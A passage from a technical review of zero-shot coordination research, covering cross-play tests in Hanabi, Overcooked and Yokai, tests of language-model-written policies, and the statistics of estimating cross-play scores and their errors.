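Wolski and colleagues started with three types of network and two strengths of entropy bonus. They then changed details such as the starting weights, the number of layers, the learning rate schedule and how heavily training relied on predicted rewards. This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. They discarded the eleven implementations with a self-play score below 5. Among the remaining eleven, partners from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89, and partners from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference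 well within the margin of error.

The experiment compares two cross-play scores. Other-Play agents in Yokai already lose points when they play with an agent from another seed instead of their own partner, and they lose hardly any more when that agent also comes from another implementation. This is encouraging for anyone who uses seeds as a substitute for independent programmers.

Discarding the weakest implementations was reasonable, because a designer would notice poor self-play scores before releasing an agent. But one team wrote all 22 versions. Separate teams might interpret the description of a method differently, or disagree about which symmetries a task has, and these differences could matter more than the number of layers. Wolski and colleagues tested one method and one base algorithm in one game, and leave open whether the result holds elsewhere. One reason for doubt is that the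 SAD agents in Hanabi, which differed in network design as well as seed, had a much larger gap than a similar agent tested only across seeds.

Pairing agents trained by different algorithms is a harder test. According to Wolski and colleagues, Keane Lucas and Ross Allen's *Any-Play* (2022) paired agents trained by different zero-shot coordination methods and proposed a new method for mixed teams. The original statement of the zero-shot coordination problem doesn't require such pairings, but people and existing products haven't agreed on a training method.

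*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why scores between seeds aren't enough. In a single Overcooked kitchen, all seeds might learn the same strategy, such as always walking clockwise around the counter. They would get high cross-play scores but be unable to work with anyone who walks the other way.

Their own agents learn by self-play, but in a new randomly generated kitchen each time, so a fixed route is of little use. In a smaller game, for example, two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for going to different green squares. In ordinary self-play, a pair can learn that one player always goes up and the other always goes down. If the starting positions and green squares keep changing, no such rule works for long, and each player has to watch where the other is heading.

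Jha and colleagues left the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of training and tested their agents in them. Agents from different runs still did better together than agents from three rival methods that had trained in those kitchens. To rule out a strategy shared by all seeds, they also paired agents across methods. They then used the scores as payoffs in a simulated contest between designers, in which more designers adopt the methods that earn more. The population moved towards the new method or a version of it with some extra practice in the test kitchen. This suggests that the agents can do more than coordinate with others trained by the same method. However, once a method becomes common in such a contest, its agents are mostly paired with each other, so the result partly reflects how well agents of the same kind play together.

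### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people. They reasoned that if separate runs of a method can't coordinate with one another, they are unlikely to coordinate with people. That reasoning supports using cross-play to reject methods, but it doesn't establish that a method that passes will coordinate with people, and their own test with people shows why.

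Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, each played one game with a self-play bot and one with an Other-Play bot. They played in random order and were told nothing about either bot. Both bots played the same shuffled decks, with different people, so that neither got easier cards. Teams that lost all three lives kept the points they had scored.

| | Self-play bot | Other-Play bot |
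|---|---|---|
| Cross-play score | 20.99 | 22.07 (average for its method) |
| Average score with people | 9.15 | 15.75 |
| Games in which the team lost all three lives | 85% | 45% |

The self-play bot looked like a fairly good partner in cross-play, where it scored only about a point below the average for the Other-Play method. With people, it scored 6.6 points below the Other-Play bot. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two, which would be very unlikely if the bots were equally good partners. The two cross-play scores aren't strictly comparable, because the self-play bot's partners differed from it only in seed, while the agents in the Other-Play average also differed in network design. This makes the Other-Play method's result more impressive. It also means that a cross-play score between seeds may overstate how good a partner an agent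 is.

Even the Other-Play bot did much worse with people than with other bots. The players weren't experts, so some of that loss probably came from weaker play rather than mismatched conventions. To separate the two causes, one would need to know how well these people played with each other.

Jha and colleagues ran a larger test, with 80 people and two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Their agents beat E3T in cross-play, averaged over five kitchens, but E3T scored higher with people. E3T adds randomness to the training partner's moves and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do. The comparison isn't exact, because people played in only two of the five kitchens. E3T had also trained in both of them, while the basic version of Jha and colleagues' agents had trained in neither.

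The people still preferred Jha and colleagues' agents, which they found more adaptable and less frustrating, and which bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person may score lower if the person has a poor plan. An agent that sticks to its own efficient routine can force the person to work around it and still deliver more soup. Which is the better partner depends on whether the aim is to deliver the most soup or to be easy to work with, and a matrix of scores measures only the first.

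### Bots that imitate people

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge therefore provides Hanabi bots trained on games from a collection of more than 147,000 played between people. Chirra and colleagues used two of these bots to test several kinds of trained agents. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, written by members of the Hanabi community, and set it to follow the first level of the H-Group conventions. The two human-like bots score 23.80 in self-play, and the Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05.

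| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 (older version) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (newer version) | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy almost eliminated the difference between self-play and cross-play. It did not improve play with the human-like bots, where the agents scored slightly lower than those from ordinary self-play, although that difference could be due to chance. The high-entropy agents come within a point of a perfect score with one another, so they are harder to dismiss as weak, undertrained players than the Rainbow agents. Their matrix is also about as even as a matrix can be.

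The theory behind the method may explain the result. Forkel and colleagues proved, for an idealised form of training, that with enough entropy all runs reach the same policy. People and bots that learned in other ways have no particular reason to reach that policy. It treats all colours alike, but it can still follow fixed conventions about which card in a hand a hint refers to, or when a hint means "play". The matrix can't show these conventions because every run shares them.

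The two versions of off-belief learning are another example. Both have nearly even matrices, and the newer one has the higher cross-play score, but the older one does almost 5 points better with the human-like bots. They differ in both their underlying learning algorithm and their level, so it isn't clear which of these matters.

None of the four methods did well with the Will-Hanabi bot. It relies on specific conventions that these agents had no chance to learn, and a team that misreads a few hints loses all its lives and scores 0. A low score with this bot therefore doesn't mean that an agent plays poorly in general. The human-like bots are also imperfect stand-ins for people. They play very well with one another, so they probably make fewer careless mistakes than the members of a board game club, and they can't become confused or annoyed.

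### Programs written by language models

In late 2026, the most striking even matrices came from Chirra and colleagues' coding agents, in which a language model writes a policy as a program. On nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, while the best cross-play score for a trained network was 4.8. With imperfect memory, Astra's programs scored 6.3 in self-play and 6.5 in cross-play, and people playing together averaged 5.7 in a small sample of games. With 16 cards and perfect memory, the programs scored 8.2 and 8.0, while a network trained by ordinary self-play failed to learn the game.

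These programs may be good at coordinating with unfamiliar partners in general. Alternatively, the models may write compatible programs because they were trained on much the same text and tend toward the same solutions. In that case, the runs would be less independent than they look, like the driving agents that started from a single policy.

Chirra and colleagues told each model that its program would play with independently written ones and that it should avoid private conventions. On OvercookedV2, they also tried asking the models only for the highest self-play score. The more capable models then got higher self-play scores, but with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The models knew the same things in both cases, so shared knowledge alone doesn't make their programs compatible; the models also have to aim for compatibility.

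The programs themselves contain evidence of adaptation. OvercookedV2's Test-Time layouts have no button for revealing the recipe, so the cooks need their own signals. One of Astra's programs places a marker on a counter and checks which ingredient its partner puts in the pot. It reuses the marker if the ingredient is right and tries another if nothing happens. When it plays the cook who can't see the recipe, it treats a change of signal during cooking as a possible correction. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 weighs 17 hypotheses about what its partner's signals mean, including that they mean nothing. Fable also tested its programs against alternative partners that it wrote itself.

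On Test-Time Simple, Astra's programs scored 161 in self-play and 155 in cross-play, while networks trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 and −81. A program that sends one fixed signal can't score that well in cross-play unless its partner already understands the signal or can learn it. The results were less even on Test-Time Wide, where programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with their own partners but only 120 with others.

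Some evidence points to a shared background. When Astra had to write a Yokai program in one attempt, without running it, its programs scored 5.4 in self-play and 5.7 in cross-play. They were already compatible before any testing, and testing then improved both scores. We would expect this if the model tends to approach the game the same way each time, but also if it can work out in advance what a stranger would understand.

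Chirra and colleagues looked for shared knowledge in three ways, starting by pairing programs written by different models. In every version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai that they tested, these pairs scored higher than agents trained with the best earlier method did when paired across seeds. The best pair was Astra and Fable, which come from different companies. So compatibility doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. But companies train their models on many of the same books and websites, so the models could still share a sense of what is natural.

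The second check was a quiz about the benchmarks. Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts or describe the problem that each one poses, yet its programs had higher cross-play scores than every earlier method on all six. The two Claude models in the quiz named all the layouts, but no model could draw one correctly. Thirdly, Chirra and colleagues designed two new kitchens:

| | Block Grid: self-play | Block Grid: cross-play | Pipeline Cook: self-play | Pipeline Cook: cross-play |
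|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

The models can't have memorised solutions to kitchens that didn't exist when they were trained, so the quiz and the new kitchens make it unlikely that the results come from remembered answers. The models could still be relying on more general common sense that also applies in new kitchens, such as the expectation that a cook who holds up an onion wants onions in the soup.

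Testing how much the programs depend on it requires partners that don't come from a language model. Chirra and colleagues used such partners only in Hanabi. The Yokai result of 7.3 comes from games between programs written by the same model, and the tests across models add only programs written by other language models. It is still unknown how these programs would play Yokai with people or with networks trained from random weights.

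The Hanabi results give some idea. The last two rows of the table are for neural networks that trained by self-play with an extra incentive to choose the same actions as a model's program:

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-like bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's programs | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Astra's programs, given H-Group conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
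| Fable's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's programs, given H-Group conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Network guided by Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Fable's programs did almost as well with the human-like bots as with one another, even without any description of human conventions. This result is much better evidence of flexibility than an even matrix. The high-entropy networks, which play far better among themselves, lost more than half their score with the same bots.

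A shared background still seems to matter, because people write about Hanabi online and the models' training data evidently included some of that writing. In a quiz on the first level of the H-Group conventions, four models earned between 83% and 89% of the points for recall. This may help explain why Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot even without a description, while no trained network in the earlier table scored above 5.56. With the description, the programs scored 20.25, close to the bot's own self-play score.

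The models don't seem to use all their knowledge of human play without some sign that their partner shares it. In three-player Hanabi, experienced players use a move called the finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a connecting card first. Without a description of the conventions, Astra's programs gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of the situations that allowed it, and with one they gave it in 43%. This restraint is useful with strangers, because a finesse that the partner doesn't recognise can lose the team a life.

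Whether we call the result general skill or common knowledge matters mainly for partners that lack the shared background. People also rely on common knowledge to coordinate with strangers, as with Schelling's focal points. The Hanabi evidence suggests that the models' programs can work with a wider range of partners than earlier agents could, but all the outside partners in those tests play in ways derived from people.

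The guided networks can be compared directly with those in the earlier table because Chirra and colleagues trained them with the same high-entropy algorithm, and the main difference was the incentive to follow a program. With Astra's programs as the guide, cross-play barely changed, from 24.43 to 24.14. The score with the human-like bots rose from 11.64 to 21.75, and the score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose from 4.41 to 21.97, which is higher than that bot scores with a copy of itself.

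## How many agents and games a conclusion needs

The scores in a cross-play matrix depend partly on whether the test games happened to be easy or hard, and partly on whether the training runs happened to produce compatible agents. Playing more games reduces the first source of error, but the second is usually much larger, and only training more agents reduces it.

### Cheap games and expensive training runs

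Suppose eight agents play 1,000 games for each off-diagonal entry, and scores between the same two agents vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 8 points. The cross-play score, averaged over all 56,000 games, then has a standard error of 8/√56,000, or about 0.03 points. Forkel and colleagues treat this kind of error as negligible because their code plays 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second. Each training run takes more than 40 hours for two players and more than 100 for five, so they usually trained only four or five agents per setting.

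Extra games are a poor substitute for extra runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of network, estimates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three.

A few runs can also give similar results by chance, which makes a finding look more certain than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained 20 runs in each of eight environments. In two of the environments, the error interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

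Two sets of four Hanabi runs by Forkel and colleagues, with the same stated settings, scored 15.45 and 22.78 in cross-play. Luck in the games can't explain the difference. Either the sets differed in some unstated way, or a cross-play score from four runs can be several points off the method's true score.

### Why the entries aren't independent

Eight agents give 56 off-diagonal entries, two for each of the 28 pairs of agents, one per seating. The 28 pairs aren't independent observations. If agent A is hard to play with, all seven of its pairs will score badly. A set of pairs in which no two share an agent can have at most four members, such as AB, CD, EF and GH.

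Averages over all pairs belong to a class that Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, named U-statistics. The theory treats the agents as independent draws from what a training method produces, and uses two quantities:

- σ₂² is the variance of the score from one randomly drawn pair to another.
- σ₁² is the variance, from one agent to another, of an agent's average score over all possible partners.

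Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, shows that the scores of two pairs have a covariance of σ₁² if they share one agent and zero if they share none. With eight agents, each pair shares an agent with 12 others, so

Variance of the cross-play score = (σ₂² + 12σ₁²)/28

For S agents, the formula is

Variance of the cross-play score = 2[σ₂² + 2(S − 2)σ₁²]/(S(S − 1))

Treating the 28 pairs as independent leaves out the term 12σ₁². How much this matters depends on why scores differ. In the game of ten equal levers, every agent matches a tenth of all possible partners, whichever lever it pulls, so σ₁² is zero and leaving out the term doesn't change the variance. If each agent instead adds a fixed amount to any team's score, σ₁² is half of σ₂², the most it can be, and the true variance is seven times what the formula gives without the term.

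### One partner for each agent

Forkel and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by using each agent in only one pairing. For a game with n players, the procedure is:

1. Train m × n joint policies and divide them into m groups of n.
2. Calculate each group's cross-play score, averaged over all seatings. Call these scores X₁ to Xₘ.
3. Take their mean as the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √m as its standard error.

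The groups share no agents, so the ordinary formula for a standard error is valid. Eight agents in a two-player game form four groups, so m = 4.

The mean over all pairs is also unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment it would average out to the method's true cross-play score. It also makes better use of the same agents:

| Why pairs differ | σ₁²/σ₂² | Variance with all 28 pairs | Variance with four separate pairs |
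|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common conventions | 0 | 0.04σ₂² | 0.25σ₂² |
| Two conventions, learned by 80% and 20% of runs | 0.26 | 0.15σ₂² | 0.25σ₂² |
| Skill alone, with each agent adding a fixed amount | 0.5 | 0.25σ₂² | 0.25σ₂² |

The mean over all pairs is never less precise than the mean over separate blocks of the sample. Rinaldo and Mesner (2016), in *Lecture 25*, call splitting the sample into blocks the naive approach, while Forkel and colleagues use that term for using all pairs.

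If eight agents form two groups of four, and partners score 10 within a group and 0 across groups, the mean score over all possible pairs is 4.3. A researcher could instead divide the agents into four separate pairs and estimate the mean from those. Of the 105 ways to do this, 24 give an estimate of 0, 72 give 5 and nine give 10. These estimates also average 4.3, but the researcher gets only one of them.

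So the usual mean is sound, and the problem is the error that papers report with it. Forkel and colleagues make this point, yet their main Hanabi table uses the usual error formula, partly to match earlier papers and partly because of the cost of training. Four runs would have given them only two separate pairs.

### Error bars that allow for shared agents

The jackknife is one way to keep all the pairs and still get a reasonable standard error. It removes each agent in turn and measures how much the mean moves. If U is the cross-play score and U₋ᵢ is the score without agent i, then

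(Standard error)² = ((S − 1)/S) × the sum of (U₋ᵢ − U)² over all i

*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) develops another variance formula for pairs that share members and extends it to directed pairs, such as the two seatings of each pair of agents in a cross-play matrix.

Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, tests such formulas on a model that could describe two conventions. Each agent has a 20% chance of being one type and an 80% chance of being the other, and a pair scores 1 if the types match and 0 otherwise. The true average is 0.68. A 95% interval should contain this number in 95% of repetitions. Huang calculated the last three rows below, and the same formulas give the first:

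| Agents | Pairs treated as independent | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 79% |
| 40 | 31% | 93% |
| 80 | 22% | 93% |
| 160 | 16% | 94% |

The error from treating pairs as independent grows with the number of agents. The number of pairs rises much faster than the number of agents, so the confidence interval shrinks too quickly.

With eight agents, even the jackknife's 95% intervals contain the true value well under 95% of the time. The main reason is that all eight agents have the same type 17% of the time, in which case every pair scores 1 and the estimated error is zero. Intervals from four separate pairs do no better, containing the true value 78% of the time. No error formula can account for a convention that none of the trained agents learned.

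The jackknife error has a useful property: it can't be smaller than the amount the mean moves when any single agent is removed. Hu and colleagues reported each cross-play score with and without the worst of twelve Hanabi agents, so their results give a minimum for the error:

| Training method | Cross-play | Published error | Minimum jackknife error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
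| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 0.65 | 2.96 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 17.65 | 0.69 | 3.44 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Other-Play's gain of 12.80 points over plain SAD still looks secure, because the minimum error of that difference is 3.0. Its gain over the auxiliary task alone is only 4.42 points, with a minimum error of 3.5. Chance in the training runs could explain this second gain, even though the published errors make it look beyond doubt.

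These errors matter only for claims about agents that nobody has trained yet. Huang points out that an average over a fixed set of entries describes only those entries. The mean for Hu and colleagues' twelve agents is uncertain only because of luck in the games. To say something about SAD in general, we have to treat the twelve as a sample, which is only roughly right because the researchers chose the agents' network designs.

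### An even matrix by luck

Suppose half of all training runs learn one convention and half learn another that is incompatible with it. Each agent after the first has a 1/2 chance of learning the same convention as the first, so S agents all agree with probability (1/2)^(S − 1). That is 1/4 for three agents, 1/16 for five and 1/128 for eight. If they all agreed, the matrix would be even, and more games between the same agents wouldn't reveal the missing convention.

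If convention k has probability pₖ, the chance that all S agents agree is

Σ pₖ^S

A rare convention is much easier to miss:

| Shares of the two conventions | 3 agents | 5 agents | 8 agents | 12 agents | Agents needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 6 |
| 80% and 20% | 52% | 33% | 17% | 7% | 14 |
| 90% and 10% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 28% | 29 |

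*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports even cross-play matrices for its self-driving agents, with five seeds for each of three pairs of cities. If half of all runs learned a second, incompatible way of driving, all five seeds in a set would still learn the same way one time in 16, and this would almost never happen in all three sets. If only a tenth of runs learned the second way, it would happen in all three sets about 21% of the time. The researchers also tested agents from many stages of training, but stages of the same run aren't independent samples, so they do little to rule out an even matrix that arose by chance.

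Chirra and colleagues used six seeds for their coding agents in Yokai, with 1,024 games per pairing. If programs split evenly between two conventions, six seeds would miss the split only 1 time in 32. But a convention that one program in ten adopts would be absent from all six more than half the time.

A strong diagonal can also arise by chance. If two conventions are equally common, two randomly chosen agents will follow different ones half the time, and their matrix will have a strong diagonal. But if conventions divide agents into separate groups and every mixed pair among twelve agents fails, there must be at least twelve groups. A large matrix in which every mixed pair fails is therefore stronger evidence of many conventions than a small matrix with even scores is of a single convention.

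### Why cross-play scores cluster

Wolski and colleagues observe that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and they advise training enough seeds to find all of them. Conventions would produce this pattern, because two agents that share a convention score about as well as in self-play, while two that don't may score close to zero. Agents that partly agree, such as two whose codes match on two numbers out of four, can form a cluster in between.

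The mean cross-play score may describe hardly any of the pairs. For one set of four Hanabi runs, Forkel and colleagues report a mean of 7.94 with a standard error of 9.60. The 9.60 must be a standard deviation, because the standard error of twelve scores between 0 and 25 can't exceed 3.8. The largest possible standard deviation with that mean is about 12, so a value of 9.60 implies that many pairs must have scored close to 0 or 25.

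When scores are clustered, estimating each group's frequency is more informative. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 joint policies for each of two lever games, played every pair for 256 games, and sorted the policies into classes whose members were compatible with one another. If half of all runs belong to a class, the standard error of its estimated share is about 3 percentage points with 320 runs and 18 points with eight.

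Researchers should therefore publish the whole matrix beside its mean. If readers have only the mean and a standard error calculated as if all entries were independent, they can't look for clusters or for agents that fail with everyone, and they can't calculate a jackknife error.

### Whether weak runs distort the mean

Wolski and colleagues tested one implementation of Other-Play in Yokai, and three of its eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. They warn that if every agent plays every other, these three take part in a disproportionate number of pairings and could make the implementation look worse than it is. They prefer an estimator that uses each seed once.

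The first half of the warning sounds right. The five stronger agents account for only 5 × 4 = 20 of the 56 off-diagonal entries, so the other 36, or 64%, involve a weak agent. But separate pairs have the same expected share. The probability that a randomly drawn pair contains a weak agent is

1 − (5/8 × 4/7) = 36/56

Dividing the agents into four pairs puts the three weak agents in either two or three of the pairs, so either 50% or 75% of the pairs include a weak agent. This share averages 64% over all possible divisions. In the all-pairs mean, it is always 64%.

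Weak runs don't bias the all-pairs mean relative to separate pairs. If a method often produces weak agents, an accurate estimate of its cross-play score should include them. Wolski and colleagues are right that the usual standard error is invalid, since one weak agent in a matrix of eight lowers 14 of the 56 cross-play entries together. They also lost less precision by using separate pairs than they would have with a single matrix of eight, because they combined results from eleven implementations.

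### Leaving agents out

Removing weak agents before building the matrix also protects against mistaking incompetence for a clash of conventions. The hand-written Hanabi agents showed that a few incompetent players can create a gap between self-play and cross-play even when no conventions clash. Wolski and colleagues used a self-play filter that guards against this, but the three weak seeds stayed in because the rule applied to each implementation's average, not to single runs.

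A self-play filter is fair if the researchers fix it in advance and a designer working alone could apply it. But it changes the claim from "agents trained this way work together" to "agents that pass this test work together". The filter becomes part of the method, so any extra computation it requires counts too. Treutlein and colleagues handled this correctly for their tie-breaking method, in which a designer trains 32 policies and keeps one. They treated their 320 policies as the work of ten designers, so the matrix for this method was 10 × 10.

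Choosing the highest self-play scores is riskier than setting a minimum. At an entropy coefficient of 0.01, Forkel and colleagues tried six values of λ, the setting that controls how heavily training relies on predicted rewards:

| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.75 | 18.04 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 5.58 |
| 0.8 | 24.41 | 14.36 |
| 0.9 | 24.18 | 22.78 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 | 22.59 |
| 1 | 23.52 | 23.14 |

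The setting with the best self-play score has the worst cross-play score, and the one with the best cross-play score is next to last in self-play. Four runs per row are too few to be sure of the exact order, but a designer who looked only at self-play would have chosen badly.

Hu and colleagues reported each method's mean cross-play score with all agents and again without the worst one, which they identified after seeing the scores. Comparing the two means shows how much a result depends on a single run. The second mean is favourable, because removing the agent with the lowest cross-play average can never lower the mean of the rest. The removal also shrinks Other-Play's gain over the auxiliary task alone from 4.42 points to 1.40, so about two thirds of that gain depended on the worst agent in each group.

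The agent removed from the group with only the auxiliary task averaged about 0.45 points with the other eleven, but it played well with its own partner. The group's self-play scores were so similar that this agent must have scored at least 23.7 in self-play, so no reasonable self-play filter would have caught it. A designer who trained a single agent this way could have got a similar one, with no warning until it played with an unfamiliar partner. One such agent in twelve is too few to say how often that would happen, since a 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 38%.
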